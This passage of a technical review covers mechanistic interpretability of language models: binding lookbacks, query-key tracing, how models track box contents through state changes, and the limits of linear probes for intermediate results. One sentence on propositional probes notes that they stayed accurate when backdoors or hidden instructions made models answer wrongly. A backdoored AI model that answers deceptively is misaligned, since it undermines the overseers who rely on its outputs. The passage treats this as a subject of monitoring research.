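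A separate subspace at the end of the question determines whether the model reports the believed or the real colour. When the researchers inserted its contents from a prompt about another object with a third colour, the model switched between the two colours in its own prompt every time and never gave the third. As with the patched colon, the inserted vector selected an answer from the context rather than supplying one. Removing this subspace from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about beliefs from 95.6 per cent to zero, so the model normally depends on it to answer these questions.

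Steele and colleagues think this selector may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but say that only a test on queries and keys could establish this. They also describe the visibility lookback as one of two ways a belief gets its value, the other being that the prompt states what Anna believes. Changing whose action she saw altered her inferred belief in 99 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, while adding a statement about visibility never altered a stated belief. These tests change the text and measure the answer, so they confirm that the model takes visibility into account, but not that it uses a lookback to do so.

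### Why a head attends where it does

Patching a whole vector can show that a reference selects the source position, but not that the selection happens in the match between queries and keys. Prakash and colleagues offer some evidence for this from the weights. The heads whose query matrices align best with the pointer's directions are in later layers, as the answer lookback requires.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, tested the match directly in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. Each image is a strip of panels, each with one letter inside one shape, and the prompt asks for the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. When they patched the final colon at layers 23 to 29 from a donor run, the model named the letter in its own image at the place where the donor's answer had been, which again was neither run's answer.

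They then patched queries and keys separately at the word "star". When eight heads used queries from a donor run that asked about a heart, the model gave the letter inside the heart in its own image in 81.0 per cent of cases. When eight heads used keys from the donor's image, the model gave the letter at the place where the star was in that image in 83.1 per cent of cases. Patching both moved the answer to the donor's location in 95.0 per cent of cases. The queries therefore carry the requested shape and the keys carry the layout in which to find it.

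In this task, the model resolves the pointer at "star", and 16 relay heads then carry it to the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues let only these heads read the altered vectors at "star" in an otherwise unedited run, the answer changed to the donor's location in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they instead kept the alteration at "star" but let the relay heads read the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases. Because the written question was the same throughout, these results establish that something the model computed at an earlier word is both transferred and used.

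Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for the tags themselves in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts put nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one of them is. For a given head, they calculated

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{same place in order}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{different place}\big]$$

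Here $q$ and $k$ are row vectors, so each product is a matrix that pairs every component of the query with every component of the key. The subtraction removes whatever contributes equally to both averages and leaves the directions in which the query and the right key match in order. Two or three directions usually captured order, while nine or ten captured the identity of the object.

Swapping the order components of two boxes' keys moved some of the head's attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping the identity components as well moved most of it, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. These edits show that both kinds of tag guide attention, but Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the final answer changed. The method also left part of the attention score unexplained, and it can find only the features researchers choose to look for.

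Feature-level tracing, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, doesn't require that choice. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few recurring components, called features. If $f_i$ is a feature at the reading position with strength $a_i$, and $g_j$ is a feature at the source position with strength $b_j$, the attention score before scaling is

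$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(f_iW_Q)\cdot(g_jW_K) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

One can then rank the pairs of features by how much each pair adds to the score. In the "Aunt Sally" example, one large contribution came from a feature for names of aunts and uncles, active on "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to edit roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that some heads compensate for the edit when their attention is not frozen, as in the Hydra effect.

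Another prompt contains the question of when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that carry "B" to the final position attend to the tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active, and steering this feature at the different options gave evidence that it plays a role in the choice. Correctness depends on the question, so it can't come from the token "1945" alone. The heads therefore select their source using a judgement the model has already made at that option's tokens, which is a richer kind of address than a place in a list.

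The method leaves out the effect of distance between words and doesn't automatically explain why a head ignores other positions. Kamath and colleagues leave entity binding and state tracking to future work, so they have not traced the lookbacks in belief stories.

They also found a case in which the match between query and key seems to take the place of a stored result. When the prompt asks whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend more strongly from the colour word to "banana" if the two fit, and others if they clash. The researchers saw no clear sign that the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with "yellow". Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The later position gets a verdict from this match that the model could not have stored at "banana", because it had not yet read the colour word.

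## Changing states: stored as the text unfolds or assembled at the question

The lists and stories discussed so far describe situations that stay the same. Many texts describe changes, as in "The cup is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1. Put the map into Box 1. Move the cup in Box 0 to Box 1. Remove the key from Box 1. Box 1 contains the". Box 1 now holds the map and the cup, but no single sentence lists both.

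The model could work out the contents of Box 1 at two different times. It might update a record as it processes the text, so that the vectors at the last "1" before the question already encode "map and cup" and the final position only has to read them. Or the earlier positions might encode only the information in their own sentences, and the final position might combine the mentions of Box 1 to work out its contents once the question identifies the box. In both cases, later positions need more than the identities of earlier tokens, because they also need information about which object goes with which box. But only a stored record would give them the finished result of several steps.

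If the model keeps a record, a probe at "1" in the removal sentence should find the map and the cup, although that sentence mentions neither. Patching in a record from another text should change the answers about every box it covers. If the model instead assembles the answer at the question, the probe should find only that the key was removed, and the patch should change only what that sentence contributes. The contents should become decodable at the final position, and only for the box being asked about.

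### Boxes whose contents stay the same

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, 2024) traced how Llama-7B answers when the text describes seven boxes whose contents don't change. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only the signal from one component to another, and found four groups of attention heads involved.

| Group | Position | What the heads do |
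|---|---|---|
| D | The box's letter in the description | Collect information from their own clause |
| C | The box's letter in the question | Attend to the earlier mention of that letter and pick up the object's place in the list |
| B | The last token | Bring that place over from the question |
| A | The last token | Use the place to find the object and fetch its word |

With only 72 heads left intact and the output of each of the others replaced by its average, the model answered 66 per cent of questions correctly, the same as with all its heads intact. With random sets of 72 heads left intact instead, it got almost none right. The account of how these heads work is an early description of what was later called the answer lookback, with the object's place in the list as the pointer.

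### Probing for the updated contents

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added state changes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Each of their texts describes seven boxes, then has up to twelve more sentences in which objects are put in, removed or moved. Most of their results come from CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code, and they repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B.

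They trained three sets of linear probes on the vectors at the final "the":

- *global* probes predict which box, if any, holds a given object;
- *local* probes predict whether the object is in the box that the question asks about;
- *mention* probes predict whether the text mentions the object at all.

Most of the 100 possible objects are absent from any one text, so the researchers scored the probes only on objects the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30 per cent (chance is about 12) and the local probes reached nearly 90 per cent (chance is 50). The mention probes also did well. The final position therefore encodes which objects the text mentions and which of them are in the queried box, but little about where the others are. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

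This result alone doesn't rule out a stored record. The model could store each box's contents at the latest sentence about that box, and answering a question about Box 1 would require only that box's contents at the final position, not those of the other six. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained probes at the box numbers in sentences that describe changes, to predict what each box held at that point. In the table, recall is the share of objects in the box that the probe predicted, and precision is the share of predicted objects that were in the box.

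| Model and position | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in a change | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in a change | 85 | 51 | 15 |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89 | 63 | 57 |

Accuracy is misleading here because, with seven boxes, a probe that always answered "no" would be right for about six in seven of the mentioned objects. Recall and precision show that the contents are much easier to decode at the final "the" than at any earlier position.

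However, these low scores are weak evidence against a record, because the probes at earlier positions were trained only on the last layer, whose output later positions can't read through attention. Later positions could use a record only if it were in a lower layer, and the model might no longer keep it in the last layer, where the vector at "1" mainly serves to predict the next token.

The final position might also apply the changes one after another through the layers. If so, probes for the contents before the latest change should do best at lower layers than probes for the final contents. In both models, probes for earlier contents did best at about the same layers as probes for the final contents, though they did less well. The models therefore seem to combine the changes in parallel.

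The models often failed the task, which is another reason for caution, because a model that can't work out a box's contents is unlikely to have stored them correctly. Excluding empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents in only 12.6 per cent of cases after one change to the queried box, and in 2.4 per cent after seven. Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.3 per cent after one change when the prompt included two worked examples but 28.8 per cent without them, and the global and local probes used prompts without examples. The test across layers reduces this problem by using only correct answers.

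### Putting in and taking out

CodeLlama-13B handles "Put the map into Box 1" much as it handles the original description. Tang and colleagues traced a circuit for each and found the same four groups of heads. The two circuits shared many heads in groups A and B but few in group D, though one D group could largely substitute for the other. Both circuits also used the same directions in the residual stream to represent the object's place.

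The model apparently treats an added object as another entry in the list and retrieves it separately. Consistent with this, when a box held both original and added objects, the first object the model named was right 91 per cent of the time. But the model rarely named both kinds, and its full answer was right only about 19 per cent of the time.

Removal has to work differently, because the correct answer leaves a word out. Adding a removal sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's logit less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though by less, when the question was about a different box. This suggests that the model suppresses the object everywhere instead of taking it out of one box.

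To find the source of this suppression, they trained probes to classify each object-box pair as absent, present or removed. Around layers 5 to 10, the probes could decode "removed" both at the object's word and at the box number in the removal sentence. When they erased the directions the probes relied on at the object's word in early layers, the model named the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number did not have this effect, even though "removed" could be decoded there too.

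The causal mask helps to explain why the tag acts on every box. In "Remove the key from Box 1", the model hasn't read "Box 1" when it processes "key", so a tag at "key" can't depend on the box that this sentence names. In the original texts this does no harm, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which a tag on the object alone should cause mistakes:

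- *Wrong box*: the text removes a hat from Box 0 although the hat is in Box 3, then asks about Box 3.
- *Same object twice*: Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0, then asks about Box 3.
- *Put back*: the text removes a peach from Box 1 and puts it into Box 0, then asks about Box 0.

| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B / Llama-3.1-70B (%) | Failures repaired by erasing the tag (%) |
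|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84 / 49 | 66 / 59 |
| Same object twice | 56 / 27 | 73 / 74 |
| Put back | 62 / 1 | 24 / 50 |

The wrong-box texts are ambiguous, since a reader might also conclude that the hat is gone and the box number is wrong. The texts with two pills are a fairer test, and both models often fail it. Llama-3.1-70B almost never fails when the object is put back, so the larger model must have some way to override the tag. Its repair rate in that case is based on only a handful of failures.

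The repair confirms the cause of many failures, but it isn't a practical solution because it uses the best layer for each situation and applies only to texts the model got wrong. Erasing the tag in every text would also bring back objects the model had correctly left out.

The tags also allow a better test for a running record than the last-layer probes do. If the text describes removing an apple from one box and then a banana from another, a running record would show at the second removal that the apple is gone. Probes trained to detect this in CodeLlama-13B performed close to chance, although probes of the same type could decode each removal within its own sentence. How the tag affects the final answer is still unclear. When Tang and colleagues patched a whole removal sentence to test whether it passes on the object's place, the answer changed as predicted in only about 15 per cent of cases.

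### A swap applied at the question

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of change. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence swaps the contents of Boxes S and R without naming any object, and a question then asks what Box R contains.

On their account, the model keeps the original binding IDs, 0 for the rabbit and 1 for the sock. If the question is about one of the two swapped boxes, the model replaces that box's ID with the other's when it retrieves the answer. For Box R, it replaces 0 with 1 and retrieves the sock. Box T isn't part of the swap, so its ID stays the same.

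In patching experiments, information about the boxes reached the answer through the swap sentence, while the object's identity came directly from its original mention. Oh and Demberg argue that if the model had updated a record, the object's identity would have passed through a box's position after the swap. But the record could hold a reference, such as "Box R: second object", in which case the final position would still have to get the word from the original sentence.

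Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with a full record. They patched the full stop after the swap sentence and asked about each box in turn. This affected only the answer about the box in the original question. If the full stop held a complete updated record, patching it should have changed every answer. Patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for all boxes, but this means little because everything that influences the answer has to pass through that position. However, the model could have stored a record at the box letters in the swap sentence, which patching only the full stop would miss.

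In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 attention heads answered 89 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the whole model and 34 per cent for random heads. One group of heads determines where attention goes. Changing the binding ID in either this group's queries or its keys redirected its attention, while changing it in both largely cancelled the redirection, as expected if matching IDs guide attention. In two Llama models, changing the keys accounted for most of the effect and changing both didn't cancel it, so the evidence for matching is weaker in those models.

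Oh and Demberg added boxes and an irrelevant second swap and got consistent results. But they didn't test several swaps that affect the same box. If a text swaps R with S and then S with T, the order of the swaps matters, and one replacement of IDs is no longer enough.

### Evidence for stored states

Earlier work seemed to show that models update what they store about each object. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied the language models BART and T5 on texts that describe beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix the liquid. A probe read the vectors at a beaker's initial description and predicted its contents after all the instructions. It was right for 75.0 per cent of beakers in BART and 75.5 per cent in T5, compared with 62.7 per cent for a baseline that assumes nothing changes. It got every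 beaker right in only 7.6 per cent of texts for BART and 14.3 per cent for T5.

The probing of BART and T5 was done on their encoders, which have no causal mask, so the first mention of a beaker can attend to later instructions. A causal mask prevents this in a model like CodeLlama, so the result can't show that such a model keeps an updated record. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) also notes that tests based on a model's predictions disagreed with the earlier probing results. Those tests suggested that models either don't represent the state of the world or don't use that representation.

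*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) decodes whole statements from a model's vectors. If a text says Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the decoded statements should include WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The method first probes for individual concepts and then pairs those whose vectors have matching values in a "binding subspace", as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. The probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They stayed accurate when hidden instructions, backdoors or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly.

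These probes are good evidence that a model encodes which facts belong together. But the jobs in this example never change, and a model that assembles its answer at the question needs such facts too.

Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, is a better candidate for a model that keeps an updated state. Tang and colleagues contrast it with their own result because probes could decode the state of the board. A move can flip several of the opponent's discs, and the list of moves doesn't include their new colours.

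The most detailed evidence comes from Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of up to 100 permutations of three or five objects. At every step, the model had to output the resulting arrangement. A model could apply one permutation per layer, but that would take far too many layers. An associative scan is much faster:

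$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\ell-1}$$

Here $h_{t,\ell}$ is the combined effect of the last $2^{\ell}$ permutations up to step $t$. The first layer combines pairs, the second combines groups of four, and the third combines groups of eight. At step 8, the model takes from position 4 the combined effect of permutations 1 to 4 and joins it to the effect of permutations 5 to 8. Seven layers are enough for 100 steps.

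To test this, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation and then restored the original vectors at all positions up to a chosen one. The number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with the layer, as the scan predicts. Some models instead computed early whether the arrangement requires an even or odd number of swaps and used a similar scan for the rest. The results strongly suggest that later positions use combinations that the model computed at earlier ones and that no input token contains, though the paper acknowledges that matching these patterns doesn't prove that a model runs exactly this algorithm.

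### Why the results might differ

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't need to update a state because the answer words appear in the text and the changes name the objects they affect. The model can find "map" and copy it. In the permutation task, the model has to compute an arrangement that the input doesn't state. In the swap experiments, the swap sentence names only boxes, but the models still seem to work out the answer at the question. This suggests that the changes don't have to name the objects, though the presence of the answer word in the text is still a plausible explanation.

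Training may matter as much. At every step, the permutation models had to output the current arrangement and Othello-GPT has to predict a move, which depends on the board. In the box texts, the model doesn't need any box's contents until the question arrives. The order of changes also matters less in many box texts, where a model can often do well by collecting the objects mentioned with a box and suppressing those removed. The present results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the tasks differ in all these ways at once. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for ordinary text.

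Some of the disagreement may also come from the probes. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum of a vector's components can reveal. In some of the permutation models that used the plain scan, linear probes could decode the final arrangement but could not decode from any layer whether it required an even or odd number of swaps, even though the arrangement determines this. A global probe could fail in the same way if a model stored the boxes' contents in a form that needs further computation to read.

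Attention knockout could test whether the model stores a record, whatever form the record takes. In the opening example, a researcher could stop the question and everything after it from attending to any sentence except "Remove the key from Box 1". If the model still answered with the map and the cup, that sentence must have held an updated record. A wrong answer would be less informative, because the record might contain only references to words in the blocked sentences.

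## Intermediate results that probes can read and the answer may not use

A question can require an intermediate result that appears nowhere in the text. To name the capital of the country where Lyon is, a model presumably identifies the country as France before it arrives at Paris. If it computes "France" at an early position, later positions can read it from the cache, just as they could read a stored record of the boxes. Researchers often look for such results with a probe at the last token of the prompt. The probe's score is hard to interpret because the vector at that token also contains traces of the question's words and numbers.

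### What a probe's score can mean

An early worry about probes was that one with many weights can learn a task from its training examples even if the model hardly encodes the property. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does about as well on arbitrary labels as on parts of speech, its accuracy is due more to the probe's own learning than to what the model encodes.

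Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode. They removed the directions from which the probe could decode the property, then measured how the model's predictions changed. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test by erasing the "removed" tag in the box texts. Both methods start from a property that a probe can decode, so neither helps to interpret a probe's failure to decode a property.

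In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) studied failures with the simplest possible target, a digit that appears in the question. The experiment used ten versions of each arithmetic word problem, differing only in the last digit of one number. Prompts that differ in a single token are called minimal pairs. Any difference between the ten prompts' vectors at the last token must therefore come from that digit, and must have arrived through attention.

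To isolate the difference, Shalev Merin subtracted the average of the ten vectors from each of them:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=0}^{9} h_j$$

A probe trained on these differences could usually identify the digit, even on types of questions it had not seen. An ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, did little better than chance (0.10). The last column shows the best score after much more training, on 5,249 questions for the two smaller models and 45,249 for the two larger ones.

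| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Ordinary probe | Ordinary probe, more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.52 |

The Ouro models are looped, meaning they run the same stack of layers several times. The score of 0.52 comes from Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, and no other layer of that model scored above 0.29.

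The ordinary probe fails because changing one digit moves the vector only slightly, while changing the question moves it much further along the same directions. The minimal-pair probe subtracts the average over the ten prompts, which removes everything they share. This gives it an advantage, because it uses other versions of the same question, but it also means the probe can't identify the digit in a single new prompt. Its success shows that the digit is present, but not that it is easy to decode.

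The problem also depends on how varied the prompts are. With bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read both numbers at the last token with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. A failed probe is therefore weakest as evidence that information is absent when it has to work across many different texts. The probes that found no running record in the box texts also had to work across different texts, though these varied less than word problems do.

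A successful probe can also mislead. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the problems, giving the number of benches in a nearby park. At the last token of Ouro-1.4B's prompts, the minimal-pair probe read that number with an accuracy of at least 0.96, and when the sentence mentioned coloured benches, it read the colour with an accuracy of at least 0.99. Yet changing the number of benches altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6 per cent of cases. The last position apparently holds information about the input whether or not the answer needs it. A probe that seems to have found the sum of two numbers may therefore have learned to compute it from information about each number.

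### Copies, mixtures and computed values

Suppose the vector holds only separate copies of two inputs, so that $h = f(a) + g(b)$. A linear probe's score is then the sum of one term that depends only on $a$ and another that depends only on $b$. Let each input be 0 or 1, and let the probe predict whether they differ. A probe using such a sum can be right in at most three of the four cases. If a linear probe gets all four right, the vector must therefore contain something that depends on both inputs together.

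Shalev Merin measures this limit by training the same kind of probe on simple codes for the input digits, and calls that probe's accuracy the copy ceiling. If the accuracy of a probe on the model's vectors exceeds the copy ceiling, the model has combined the inputs.

A model may not have computed the sum of two digits even when a probe can decode it. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the result of a one-digit calculation, probes could decode the sum and difference of the two digits almost perfectly, but they did equally well on four random functions of the same digits. If a model represented every pair of digits distinctly, a probe could learn any function of the pair, including many that the model never computes.

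A further test therefore compares problems that are identical except for the operation. Let $D_+$ be how much more strongly the vectors encode $a+b$ than $a-b$ in addition problems, and $D_-$ how much more strongly they encode $a-b$ than $a+b$ in subtraction problems. The test score is

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

A model that always favours sums raises $D_+$ and lowers $D_-$ by the same amount, so a fixed preference cancels out. The first version of the test compared probe accuracies. It failed to detect a result that the model was about to write, because every function of the digits was already decodable. The revised test compares how much of the vectors' variance each result explains. It passed two new controls, but in small transformers it also gave a positive result at positions where nothing used the value, so it tests only whether a value is present.

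To test use, Shalev Merin replaces only the part of the vector that encodes the candidate result:

$$h \leftarrow h + UU^{\top}(h' - h)$$

Here $h$ comes from the current problem and $h'$ from another, and the columns of $U$ span the directions along which the average vector changes with the candidate result. If the model uses the result, this edit, called a clamp, should make it answer as though it had computed the other problem's value. However, the same directions may also carry a copy of an input digit, and the model may respond to that copy. The copy-controlled clamp therefore first removes from $U$ the directions that encode the inputs. In one arithmetic test, an ordinary clamp changed a written result in 30 per cent of pairs, but the copy-controlled clamp did so in only 2 per cent.

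If the model encodes a result partly along the same directions as its inputs, the control, which removes those directions, also removes part of the result. Shalev Merin checked this in five small transformers trained on a task where they certainly used an unwritten value. When the control left only 26 to 44 per cent of the value's directions, the clamp detected the value in three of the models. In another, it detected no use, although the ordinary clamp changed the answer in 97 per cent of pairs. A null finding from a copy-controlled clamp is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use an intermediate result, unless the control leaves most of that result's directions in place.

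Some ambiguities remain after all of these tests. Ouro-1.4B solved word problems of the form $a+b-c$ without writing $a+b$. Just before it wrote the answer's last digit, the vector encoded $a+b$ in addition problems and $a-b$ in the corresponding subtraction problems, as expected of a computed intermediate result. But $a+b$ also equals the answer plus $c$, so no probe could distinguish this from a vector that combines the finished answer with a copy of $c$. Clamping the intermediate result changed the digit in about 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random clamp and 91 per cent for clamping the answer itself. It remains unclear whether the model uses the intermediate result.

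### The unwritten country

A two-step question has an unstated middle item, called the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for it in six LLaMA and Pythia models. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they excluded questions it could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

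Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge entity with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a separate prompt and has the model describe the entity the vector encodes. They recovered the bridge entity, John Lennon in this example, from the vector at "Imagine" in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, usually in the early layers. They recovered it from the vector at the final token in 25 to 75 per cent of cases, in later layers. The final token also yielded the answer in 71 to 86 per cent of the questions the models got right. They conclude that the model finds the bridge entity at "Imagine", passes it on, and completes the second step at the end of the prompt.

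The evidence that the model carries the bridge entity to the final token is mixed. Decoding John Lennon at the final token doesn't establish that the model copied him from the "Imagine" position, since it could have worked him out again from the song's title. Biran and colleagues report signs of transfer in 71 to 97 per cent of cases, but they count a case if any of three methods detects it, and only one of the three is attention knockout. In three of the six models, the answer also became decodable at the final token in an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did, which would be odd if the model needed the bridge entity there to find the answer. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so this is only a hint.

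Shalev Merin tested directly whether Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, uses the intermediate result. The prompts had the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" and covered 1,038 cities in 25 countries for which the model got both the country and the capital right. In preliminary tests, Shalev Merin replaced the whole vector at one position with the vector from a prompt about a city in another country, and counted how often the model then named that country's capital.

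| After layer | Country decodable at the last token (%) | Patch at the last token changes the capital (%) | Patch at the city changes the capital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0 to 5 | 82 to 84 |
| 8 | 81 | 0 to 5 | 82 to 84 |
| 12 | 92 to 100 | 0 to 5 | 82 to 84 |
| 16 | 92 to 100 | 0 to 5 | 72 |
| 20 | 92 to 100 | 0 to 5 | 58 |
| 24 | 92 to 100 | 100 | 0 |

From layer 12 to layer 20, a probe could read the country at the last token, but replacing the whole vector there made almost no difference to the answer. Because the patches replaced the whole vector, they can't have missed the country by targeting the wrong directions. The last position evidently receives the information used for the answer from other positions between layers 20 and 24, where the effect of patching moves from the city to the end of the prompt.

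Further patches indicate that the answer takes the country from the city's position. Patching in a vector for another city in the same country left the answer unchanged in 99 per cent of cases. A vector for a person made the model name the capital of that person's country of birth in 63 to 70 per cent of cases, although a city and a person have little in common here except a country. A vector for a country's name made the model name that country's capital in 96 to 100 per cent. The result of the copy-controlled clamp is consistent with this. Replacing only the country's directions at the city's last token in layers 8, 12 and 16 changed the answer in 79 per cent of pairs, nearly as often as replacing the whole vector (85 per cent). Replacing the directions that encode the city's name never changed it. The control removed only about 1 per cent of the country's directions, so it barely weakened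 the clamp.

The later position therefore depends on something the model worked out at the city's name, as in single-step recall. The amount of information is again small, at most $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$ bits for 25 countries, compared with one bit in most of the binding tests.

The experiments don't show where the second step takes place. The words "the capital of the country" come before the city, so the model can already use the request for a capital when it processes the city's name. It could derive Paris from France at the city's position, in the layers above the clamp, and send only "Paris" to the end. The same is possible for "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", which has the same word order.

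Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts separately. They took a vector from a higher layer and inserted it at the same position in a lower layer, which they call back-patching. For 32 to 66 per cent of these questions, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. When the bridge entity appears late, the model has already passed the lower layers where it retrieves facts, and back-patching gives it another chance to use them. The success rates count the best of many layer pairs for each question, so they don't show that an arbitrary back-patch would help.

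### Arithmetic before and without a chain of thought

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For the problem "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", the chain might include "B=5" and "A=1+5" before the answer "A=6". The model could compute the value of B while reading the problem and write it later, or compute it when writing the chain.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models compute the answer during the chain of thought rather than before it. They trained a separate linear probe for each token, layer and variable, and counted a value as computed once a probe's accuracy exceeded 90 per cent. On problems where the answer A depends on a sub-answer B, the best probes before the chain read B with 29 to 67 per cent accuracy and A with 18 to 26 per cent across nine models. Within the chain,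 the best probes' accuracy reached 93 to 100 per cent for both.

Before the chain, the probes may have partly succeeded by picking up traces of each equation's digits, regardless of whether the model would need the result. Their success therefore need not mean that the model was preparing B. In another version, the problem also contained "C=4+5", which the answer doesn't need. Kudo and colleagues interpret the low score for C, about 44 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, as a sign that the model may skip unnecessary calculations. But the score for B before the chain was only 48 per cent.

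They also patched groups of vectors, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the text of the chain fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching "B=2+3" in the problem had almost no effect on the value the model wrote for B, but patching the repetition of "B=2+3" in the chain affected it. This is good evidence that the chain doesn't rely on an earlier sub-answer, but it can't show that none existed, because the chain repeats everything needed to compute B again.

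When Shalev Merin repeated the analysis in Qwen2.5-7B, the probe read the sub-answer with 64 per cent accuracy before the chain. The same kind of probe read the first digit of B's equation with only 59 per cent accuracy at the last prompt token, although minimal pairs revealed the digit perfectly at that position. The 90 per cent rule would therefore count a digit from the prompt as absent, so it can't establish that a sub-answer is absent either.

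In a shorter format, where the chain went straight to "b = 5, a = 6", replacing the vector at the end of b's equation changed the written sub-answer in 96 per cent of pairs. Replacing only the directions that encode the digit at that position changed it just as often, but replacing only the sub-answer's own directions, with the copies removed, changed it in 2 per cent. The model apparently took the digit from the equation and calculated b just before writing it.

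A model that answers without a chain of thought has to do the whole calculation internally, so it has more need to store sub-answers. When Kudo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B this way, it was right 77.8 per cent of the time, and no probe reached 90 per cent accuracy. They suggest that a model that fails a problem is also unlikely to represent its sub-answers. The 90 per cent threshold is again a poor test, because a probe that decoded the model's own answers perfectly would match the correct ones only 77.8 per cent of the time.

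Shalev Merin tested whether the positions between b's equation and the answer carry the sub-answer. The design uses pairs of problems with the same answer. For example:

- Original problem: $a = 2 + b$ and $b = 3 + 1$, so $b$ is 4 and $a$ is 6.
- Second problem: $a = 1 + b$ and $b = 3 + 2$, so $b$ is 5 and $a$ is 6.

If some position in between carries $b$, inserting its vectors from the second problem should make the model calculate $2 + 5 = 7$, which is the answer to neither problem. The five positions in between are the semicolon, the question's letter, the question mark, and the "a" and "=" that begin the answer. Shalev Merin replaced the vectors at all five together, after every layer but the last. In a separate patch for comparison, Shalev Merin replaced the vectors at the digit that differed between the two equations for $b$.

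| Pairs | Vectors replaced | Predicted answer, first digit differs (%) | Predicted answer, second digit differs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | All five positions | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Same answer | The digit that differs | 90 | 88 |
| Different answers | All five positions | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Different answers | The digit that differs | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The first two rows show that the model reads the original digits and hardly ever relies on these five positions to pass on the sub-answer alone. The effect of replacing the first digit fell from 70 per cent after layer 22 to 2 per cent after layer 23, so the position that predicts the answer receives its input late in this 28-layer model. The model may then do both steps of the calculation at once, or it may have memorised the answers to such small problems.

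The answer could still depend on a sub-answer stored at the end of b's equation, which is not one of the five positions. The model has read both digits by then, so it could calculate $b$ there. When only the first digit differed, the last token of the equation was the same in both problems, and replacing its vectors gave the predicted answer in 6 per cent of pairs. When the second digit differed, replacing the directions that encode that digit gave the predicted answer in 88 per cent of pairs, while replacing the sub-answer's remaining directions did so in 4 per cent. The information the model uses from that position is therefore mostly the digit itself.

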